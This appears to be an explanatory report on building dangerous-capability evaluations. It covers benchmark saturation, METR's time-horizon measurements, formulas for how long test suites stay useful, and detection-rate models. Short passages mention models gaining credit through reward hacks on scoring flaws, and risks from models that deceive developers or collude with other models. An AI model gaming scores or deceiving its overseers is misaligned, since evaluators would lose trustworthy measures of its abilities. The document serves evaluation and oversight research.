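# Building dangerous-capability evaluations before models reach their ceiling

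## What dangerous-capability tests are and how they reach a ceiling

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and public bodies like the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to using the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A test reaches its ceiling when the best models solve nearly every task in it. Further gains in ability then no longer change the score, and evaluators need a harder test, which can take months to build.

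*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill that doesn't do this isn't dangerous under that definition. For hacking, the constraint is skilled labour. CyberSecEval 2, for example, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

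In biology the constraint is often know-how, so some evaluators test people rather than the model alone. An uplift trial compares people with and without AI help on the same task. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a 153-person trial in a laboratory found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the work.

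Tests of AI research assess whether a model could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps beyond the pace human evaluators can follow. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with eight hours of working time. Kwa and colleagues count a model as successful on a problem if it matches the average score of people who worked on that problem for seven to nine hours.

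### What a failed test proves

A model's success on a test is more conclusive than its failure. A model that exploits a software flaw can exploit flaws of that kind, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime ran the same model with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

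Decisions about safeguards still rely heavily on rule-outs, which treat a model's failure on a test as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability and so does not yet need the matching protections. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test of observed behaviour can set an upper bound on what a model can do. The Naptime case supports the weaker conclusion that a careless setup can understate a model's ability many times over. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, for misuse by humans, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out the ability, though they doubt that current evaluators are.

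Developers try to allow for the remaining doubt with a safety buffer, a gap between the capability level that triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous. The buffer helps only if the warning signs appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model could reach both levels at once, or so close together that the next scheduled test comes too late.

Even with a perfect setup, evaluators can run only a limited number of trials, so a dangerous capability may not show up in the results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a rule-out as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether the number of successes in a set of independent trials is low enough to reject a true success rate at or above a dangerous level. In the simplest case, the model fails all n trials, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n if its true success rate is p. To get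 that probability below 5%, evaluators need 29 straight failures if the dangerous rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. Each success raises the number of trials required, and if the model succeeds more often than the dangerous rate, no number of trials is enough to rule the capability out.

To rule out a dangerous capability, developers need tasks that the model still fails and that are no harder than the dangerous act itself. A model could fail a harder task and still be capable of the act. When developers run out of suitable tasks, they turn to weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had few unsaturated tests of autonomous work left for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

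### Ceilings and saturation

A test's ceiling is the level of ability above which evaluators can no longer use it to tell models apart or to put an upper bound on what they can do. The ceiling can be below 100%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but its scores illustrate the point. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that random guessing earns 25%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025.

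About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer loses the point, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 therefore had about three points left to gain, rather than the almost ten it would have had if 100% were achievable. Faulty tasks do more harm in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because failure on a broken task looks the same as inability and can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model lacks the capability.

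Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, close enough for chance to explain the differences. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark in this condition saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the top scores cluster well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated instead.

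The saturation index measures this using the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. The standard error calculation uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. On a test with 2,500 questions, the index is about 0.88 if the top five scores range from 90% to 92%, and about 0.001 if they range from 70% to 90%.

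Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks. Of these, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they label high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. "About half" is a fair summary, but the exact count is less reliable. The formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it measures little besides how close the models' scores are to each other. Five models scoring between 20% and 22% on the same 2,500 questions would get an index of 0.94, even though the test would have plenty of room for higher scores. The labels also depend on the formula's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly the number of questions counts, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only about a fifth of them kept the same label.

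The study is more useful for understanding what delays saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but expert time is expensive. The benchmarks tested general language ability, so these findings are indirect evidence about tests of hacking or biology.

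### Measuring ability in human working time

Percentage scores also cannot be compared across tests of different difficulty, such as 90% on one test and 40% on a harder one. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, addressed this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR computed it as follows.

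1. Time the humans. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and each timed attempt is a baseline. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which one very slow attempt has less pull. The first suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest was to pick out the shell script from four file names (three seconds), and a long one was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies (eight hours). METR collected more than 800 baselines, 2,529 hours of work in all.
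2. Run the model. It attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The predicted success rate on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where the fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the results. The curve starts near 100% for short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones, and β sets how steeply.
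4. Read off the 50% point. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.

For a model with a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it was about seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

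A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish much faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be reliable at some tasks at or beyond its horizon, which matters if one of them is dangerous.

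The human times are also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite use an expert's estimate instead of usable baselines. It also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the results to account for uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals around horizons widened by 14%, while doubling times changed by less than 10%.

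A ceiling shows up in those intervals. METR calculates them by bootstrap, resampling the task families, tasks and runs thousands of times, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the estimates. A model in the middle of the suite solves many easier tasks and fails many harder ones, which constrains the curve from both sides. On the first suite, GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes had an interval from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, roughly a factor of two each way.

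When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its many successes on medium tasks still constrain the lower limit, but only a handful of failures on long tasks constrain the upper one. Some of the random redraws leave out most of those failures, and in those redraws the curve has barely begun to fall by the longest task and crosses 50% far beyond it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives one model's interval before and after METR added long tasks. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with an interval from 110 to 1,268, so the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate. METR then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit fell to 2.3 times the new estimate.

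The improvement did not last. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this to a nearly saturated suite. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. The upper end of 66 hours therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from the model's measured performance. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about eight hours or about 20. METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and used tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

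Safety decisions depend on the upper limit, because a firm lower limit does little to help a developer judge whether a model might already be past a dangerous level.

### Promises that depend on tests

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated safety measure, such as adding safeguards or stopping, if a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, for example, lists its thresholds in a table beside the protections it plans for each.

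To keep such a promise, the developer needs a test that can still show when a model has reached the threshold. Whether one is available depends on lead time and useful life. Lead time runs from the decision to build a test to its first trustworthy result. Useful life runs from a test's first use until the best models reach its ceiling. MMLU came out in 2020 and its top scores had bunched together by 2024, so its useful life was about four years. If a replacement takes longer to build than the current test will last, work on it has to start before anyone has used the current test.

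## How build time and capability growth determine when a test runs out

The models that are hardest for a new test to measure are the ones developers release near the end of its useful life, and these don't exist when work on the test begins. Evaluators therefore have to guess how long the best models' time horizon will be when those models come out, and write tasks longer than that.

### The headroom formula

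Suppose the best models' horizon is H hours today and doubles every D months. After t months it is H × 2^(t/D). If a suite takes L months to build and must last another U months, the last models it has to measure arrive L + U months from now, so its longest tasks must exceed

H × 2^((L+U)/D)

hours of human work. The exponent counts the doublings between the decision to build the suite and the end of its useful life.

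*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models in November 2026 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so let H be 40 hours. Suppose the suite takes 12 months to build and lasts for six months. These inputs are all illustrative. The doubling time could be seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, or 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate for recent models. The table includes both, plus one value below 3.6 months and one above.

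| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Longest tasks must exceed | In 40-hour weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 240 hours | 6 |
| 4.9 months | 3.7 | about 510 hours | 13 |
| 3.6 months | 5.0 | 1,280 hours | 32 |
| 2.1 months | 8.6 | about 15,200 hours | 380 |

The target is sensitive to the doubling time, D, because D is in the exponent, whereas an error in H only multiplies the answer. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 1,280-hour target anywhere from about 560 to 2,900 hours. Shortening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.1 multiplies the target by 12. Even a 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time gives a range of about 930 to 1,880 hours.

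For a suite whose longest task takes T hours, the same relation gives a useful life of U = D × log₂(T/H) − L, which can be negative. Suppose a team planned for a seven-month doubling time and wrote tasks of up to 240 hours, but the models' horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead. The models would pass 240 hours after about nine months, nearly three months before the suite was ready.

Building the test faster helps most when capability growth is fast. If the team finishes in six months instead of 12, the target falls from 1,280 hours to about 400 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and from 240 hours to about 130 hours with a doubling time of seven months.

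All these targets are minimums, because a model whose horizon equals the length of the longest task still solves that task about half the time, too often to rule out a dangerous capability. Lowering that success rate to 20% could require tasks four times as long, or 5,120 hours instead of 1,280. METR's experience suggests that tasks about twice as long might be enough, since METR treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable on a suite with tasks of up to 30 hours.

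### How steady is the growth?

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant for the whole 18 months. The historical record gives this some support. METR found that an exponential trend fit models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates faster than any exponential.

It is less clear which doubling time to use. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, the same results gave 89 days. With the other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of 131 days leads to a target of about 730 hours, and 89 days leads to about 2,900 hours.

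Forecasters close to the data have misjudged the pace too. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely upper end of around 40. Weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is well above her first central guess and well below her second. Someone designing a test suite in January would have needed a similar forecast, probably over a longer period.

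Growth may also be speeding up because AI systems now do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates to calculate that the speed-up from AI alone is 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

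If the doubling time changes, the exponent is the sum of the doublings in each period. Nine months at 3.6 months per doubling and nine more at 1.8 come to 7.5 doublings, which raises the target from 1,280 hours to about 7,240. The example is hypothetical, since faster research would not necessarily shorten the doubling time by the same factor. But if growth accelerates, a team that uses today's doubling time will set its target too low.

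A team building a biology test also cannot reuse the software figures. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, so the team needs a separate estimate of H. It may need one for D as well. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that skills without easy checks may not have sped up in the same way.

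### Does a longer task stay harder?

The formula also assumes that the time a task takes humans reflects how hard it is for an AI model, so that a 1,280-hour task is harder than a 240-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relationship holds reasonably well over most of METR's existing range. They see no reason in principle for it to continue with longer tasks, and doubt that evaluators can easily extend the suite to tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off after 300 hours, models will start solving 300-hour and 1,280-hour tasks at about the same time, and the longer tasks won't extend the suite's useful life. If difficulty rises more steeply, the suite will last longer than planned.

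People can break up long projects, which Cotra sees as a reason to expect some levelling off. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project splits much more easily, and a project of several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that people can work on in parallel. In the extreme case, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

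METR's definition of a task already counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. Projects that look like a single piece of work until someone finds a good way to divide them are harder to classify. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. By that measure, a 1,280-hour task that eight people could finish in a month would rank as much less difficult than a task of the same length that one person had to do alone.

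### When tests cover some dangers better than others

The headroom formula gives the length of the longest tasks but not how many tasks to write at each level below that. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) addresses this with a mathematical framework for how evaluators detect, or fail to detect, that models have become dangerous.

One theoretical model places all tests on a single scale of severity, y. Each level has a detection rate r(y), which is higher where evaluators have more good tests. The best AI model's true level is y_t, and it fails every test above that level. Evaluators estimate its danger as the highest level at which any test detects a dangerous ability.

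To find how that estimate behaves, take some level y below y_t and cut the range between them into thin slices. In a slice of width du at level u, the chance of a detection is r(u)du, so the chance of no detection is 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these chances together across all the slices gives

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

F(y) is the probability that the estimate is y or lower. If evaluators set a danger threshold at y*, F(y*) is the probability that they haven't noticed the model crossing it. With a constant detection rate k, that probability is exp(−k(y_t − y*)), so it shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold.

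Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and compare a high detection rate of 2 with a low one of 0.5. They first keep the rate constant across the scale. They then let it drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests. Finally they reverse the arrangement, with a rate of 0.1 up to level 6 and good testing above it. The formula gives these chances that the crossing is still unnoticed:

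| Where evaluators test well | Detection rate there | Unnoticed when the model is at 6 | Unnoticed when the model is at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole scale | 2 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Whole scale | 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| Only up to 6 | 2 | 14% | 9% |
| Only up to 6 | 0.5 | 61% | 41% |
| Only above 6 | 2 | 90% | under 0.1% |
| Only above 6 | 0.5 | 90% | 12% |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they cover the whole scale. At a rate of 0.5, evaluators catch the crossing 92% of the time by level 10, because each new test gives them another chance to detect it. When testing drops off at level 6, most of those later chances disappear. The probability that these evaluators miss the crossing at level 10 rises from 8% to 41%, and even the high-rate evaluators miss it 9% of the time.

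The average delay before detection can mislead because it includes only the crossings that evaluators eventually detect. When testing stops early, the average for the low-rate evaluators falls from about 1.5 steps on the scale to 1.27, even though they detect far fewer crossings.

Where evaluators place the threshold matters as much as how good their tests are. If the threshold is at 8, where both groups have only the 0.1 rate, each group has an 82% chance of never noticing the crossing, however well it tests lower levels.

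Bova and colleagues identify two failure modes from these examples, one of which is growing underestimation. With a constant detection rate, the estimate settles at a fixed distance below the true capability level, about half a step at a rate of 2 and two steps at a rate of 0.5. Once models move into the poorly tested range, the gap widens with nearly every advance. For the evaluators with a high detection rate who test only up to level 6, the formula gives an average gap of 0.5 steps when the model is at level 6 and 3.6 steps when it is at level 10.

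The other failure mode is late detection, which happens when evaluators have plenty of tests below the threshold and few above it. Their results may look informative until a model crosses the threshold, but then the evaluators have too few harder tests to detect the crossing.

### Dividing effort between near and far tests

Putting all the good tests beyond the threshold solves only part of the problem. In the reversed arrangement, the high-rate evaluators almost always detect the crossing eventually, but there is a 90% chance that they still haven't detected it when the model reaches level 6. They also get very little warning. When the model is at level 5, they estimate its level at about 1.1 on average, so a government or developer relying on that estimate would see no reason to prepare.

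If evaluators test only near their current estimate of what models can do, errors build up over time, because that estimate tends to be too low and leads them to place the next round of tests too low as well. Bova and colleagues advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier, which track progress, and more severe tests, which limit how long it can take to notice that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, which is compatible with this split. Its example of a critical level for hacking is a 10% success rate at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage.

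If a suite takes a year to build and models have a 40-hour horizon when work starts, the headroom formula gives a horizon of about 400 hours at launch with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 1,280 hours six months later. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon at launch is only about 130 hours. A team that doesn't know which rate will hold needs tasks ranging from roughly 130 hours to well over 1,000. Tasks of 40 hours would be too easy by launch at either rate.

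Evaluators who start late have less time to build the same coverage and fewer past results from which to judge how quickly danger is rising. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that the longer evaluators wait, the more money they must spend in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger early.

They also simulate what happens if competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests. At first the estimates improve, because earlier spending has produced tests for levels that models haven't reached. Once models outgrow those tests, underestimation jumps just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very small. A good record of tracking past models is therefore weak evidence that the tests will work on the next ones, unless someone has kept paying for harder tests.

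### How far the framework can be trusted

Bova and colleagues don't claim that their numbers describe any real set of tests. They considered inferring detection rates from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but decided this was too difficult to attempt in that paper. They also say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The general results about gaps in coverage seem more reliable than any particular percentage, because they depend mainly on evaluators being less likely to find dangers they barely test for.

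Using a single scale of danger is a large simplification. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities, such as a model that can plan over long periods, deceive its developers and collude with other models. Such a model might be only moderately capable at each of these and still be very dangerous. Real models also pass some hard tests while failing easier ones, as GPT-5 did on tasks that take humans a similar amount of time, so a failure at level 6 gives much less assurance about level 7 than the framework implies.

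A more practical problem is that the framework assumes tests never produce false positives. The estimate is the highest level detected, so one mistaken success can set it. If evaluators run 50 tests above a model's true level and each has a 1% chance of wrongly registering a success, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The estimate never goes down in the framework, so the error would persist.

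Models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call a reward hack. METR searches its results for suspicious runs, automatically and by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Evaluators need to do this kind of checking before raising an alarm over a single detection.

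The framework is also incomplete for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because the highest danger detected is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Bova and colleagues leave the upper bound to future work. The detection rates still indicate how little evidence of safety a negative result may provide. At a rate of 0.1, evaluators have a 90% chance of detecting nothing past the threshold even when a model is a full step beyond it.

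Bova and colleagues assume that the same resources yield about the same detection rate at any level of danger, which is the hardest of their assumptions to defend for long software tasks. If tasks double in length with each step up the scale, each baseline also takes twice as many hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task. If everyone finished on schedule, four attempts would take 960 hours for a 240-hour task and 5,120 hours for a 1,280-hour task. The second figure is about twice the hours METR spent on all the baselines for its first suite.

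Long tasks also delay the suite. One person working 40 hours a week needs more than seven months for a 1,280-hour task, so a baseline fits into a 12-month build only if the task is ready to attempt within the first four or five months. A 15,200-hour task doesn't fit at all. The headroom formula treats the build time L as independent of task length, but longer tasks can increase L, which then requires even longer tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each delay of that length doubles the target. Evaluators can avoid some of this delay by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing anyone, as METR did for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged suite. This makes the measure of difficulty less certain for the tasks that determine the suite's upper limit.

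## METR's first software task suite and its 16-hour limit

METR published its first time-horizon suite in March 2025 and a larger version in January 2026. By May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR dates its changes and publishes most of its data, so readers can work out how long each version lasted and why the larger one helped so briefly.

### What METR built

Kwa and colleagues drew the first suite's 170 tasks from three sets. They took 97 from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven came from METR's RE-Bench.

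Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66 tasks and called them SWAA, for software atomic actions. Each is a single step of a programmer's work that takes one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR needed tasks this short to measure early models like GPT-2, whose time horizon was about two seconds.

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. One task is to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Automatic scoring lets METR run about a thousand attempts without hiring graders, but it limits the suite to tasks whose results a program can check.

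METR confirmed that every task was possible by having someone, often a staff member, complete it at least once. For SWAA, METR wrote 71 tasks before running any model on them, so that it couldn't favour tasks that models found easy or hard. It then dropped five that more than one person had failed. METR keeps about 85% of the enlarged suite private to make it harder for developers to train on the tasks.

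### Timing people

Contractors timed the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of which succeeded. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a special web app, because the usual setup adds more time than some of these tasks take.

SWAA attempts lasted seconds, so nearly all of the 2,529 hours of baselines went to the other 558 attempts, at about four and a half hours each, or almost nine hours per success. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the total would be about $126,000, excluding bonuses and the time staff spent writing and checking tasks. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa described both task construction and baselining as "super expensive" and said the team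 had done the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result.

METR paid contractors bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than other contractors. A contractor stuck on a hard task could therefore expect to earn more by guessing, or by giving up and moving on. Kwa and colleagues think this explains many of the contractors' failures. Measured the same way as a model, the contractors had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task.

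People often succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at long tasks. Measuring task length only from successful attempts probably makes these tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time were the most likely to give up. METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated how long they would take.

### The January 2026 extension

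The first suite worked well for about nine months, until METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 with an unusually wide confidence interval. Six weeks later, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

| | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 19 March 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
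| Long tasks with human baselines | 6 | 5 |
| Longest task | about 30 hours | about 30 hours |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number on which it had timed people fell by one, and the longest task didn't get any longer. Lee's example from the top of the range is fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. In the headroom formula, useful life depends on the length of the longest task. The extra tasks narrowed METR's intervals for models below the ceiling but didn't raise the ceiling.

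The origin of the new tasks explains why. According to METR, all 73 were HCAST tasks that it had left out of the first suite and that later passed its quality checks. Kwa explained in his note that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If a task spends much of that time waiting for checks, models may be close to managing it when it enters the suite.

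Ten months passed between the two versions, even though METR was mainly finishing existing tasks. METR was also measuring new models in that time, so ten months overstates the work on the extension. But most of the task writing was done before those ten months, so a suite of entirely new tasks would presumably take the same staff longer.

METR removed 15 of the original tasks and revised 53 others, which together made up 40% of the first published suite. The reason was generally that the description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. The new mix of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models account for the shorter doubling time that METR reported for the period since 2023.

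### How long the extension lasted

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February, 22 days after releasing the larger suite. The upper limit of the model's estimate, 66 hours, was again too high to be of much use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the new suite as "nearly saturated" and calls for longer tasks.

On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, together with the notice about measurements above 16 hours. The extension had been useful for three weeks to developers who needed a firm upper limit on the best model, and for about 14 weeks to people following the general trend. METR had anticipated this problem, acknowledging in its January announcement that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks, even in the larger suite.

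Running the suite uses up some of that time. METR first sets up access to a model and chooses a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in total. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need fixing and reviewers need time, though the runs could in theory finish in a day. Two weeks is a seventh of the extension's 99 days and most of its first 22 days. In May, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon.

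On 20 November, 28 weeks after the notice, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite with much longer tasks. Even on the generous count, the extension was useful for only half that time.

### How one task or one setting moves the estimate

Near the ceiling, a small change to the tasks or the analysis can change a model's estimated horizon by hours. Joel Becker told Lee that Opus 4.6's estimate was about 14.5 hours, and that one task more or less could have moved it to eight or 20 hours. METR's corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes.

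METR's correction on 3 March removed the effect of regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that favoured shallow success curves over steep ones. A strong model can easily do most of the tasks, so its curve has to start high. A shallow curve that starts high falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the estimated horizon too long. After the correction, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of older models, which had plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons, changed less.

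METR also edited Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only turned failures into successes, the estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures in the real data make the fitted curve shallower and the estimated horizon longer.

The choice of tasks made a larger difference. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four RE-Bench problems, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The scores therefore look legitimate, but almost five hours of Opus 4.6's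 horizon came from a handful of optimisation problems, a kind of work at which it is especially good.

To narrow the interval, evaluators need more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the time, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A seventh attempt at a task therefore reveals little that the first six didn't.

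### What longer baselines would cost

Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. At $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000. If half of the attempts fail, each successful baseline costs $16,000 on average. METR typically makes four attempts at each task, which would cost $32,000. For ten such tasks, the baselines alone would cost $320,000, roughly two and a half times the estimated total for all baselines in the first suite.

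Pay doesn't seem to be the whole problem. At the minimum rate, one attempt at each of the 26 long tasks that METR hadn't timed would have cost between $10,400, if each took eight hours, and $39,000, if each took 30. Even doubled to allow for failed attempts, those sums would be modest compared with what METR had already spent.

Finding willing people may be harder. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs to make time. A full-time contractor needs four weeks to do 160 hours of work, but someone who keeps their job and spends ten hours a week on the task needs 16 weeks, which is longer than the January extension lasted.

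Lee expected tasks of up to 160 hours to keep the suite useful for at least a couple more years. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or about two years at his assumed rate of one doubling every six or seven months. It takes 16 months at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 11 months at the 89-day figure for models since 2024, and part of that time would be spent building the tasks.

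### Cotra's forecast

Anyone commissioning those tasks in January 2026 had to guess how capable models would be when the work was finished. Cotra, for example, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by year-end, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40.

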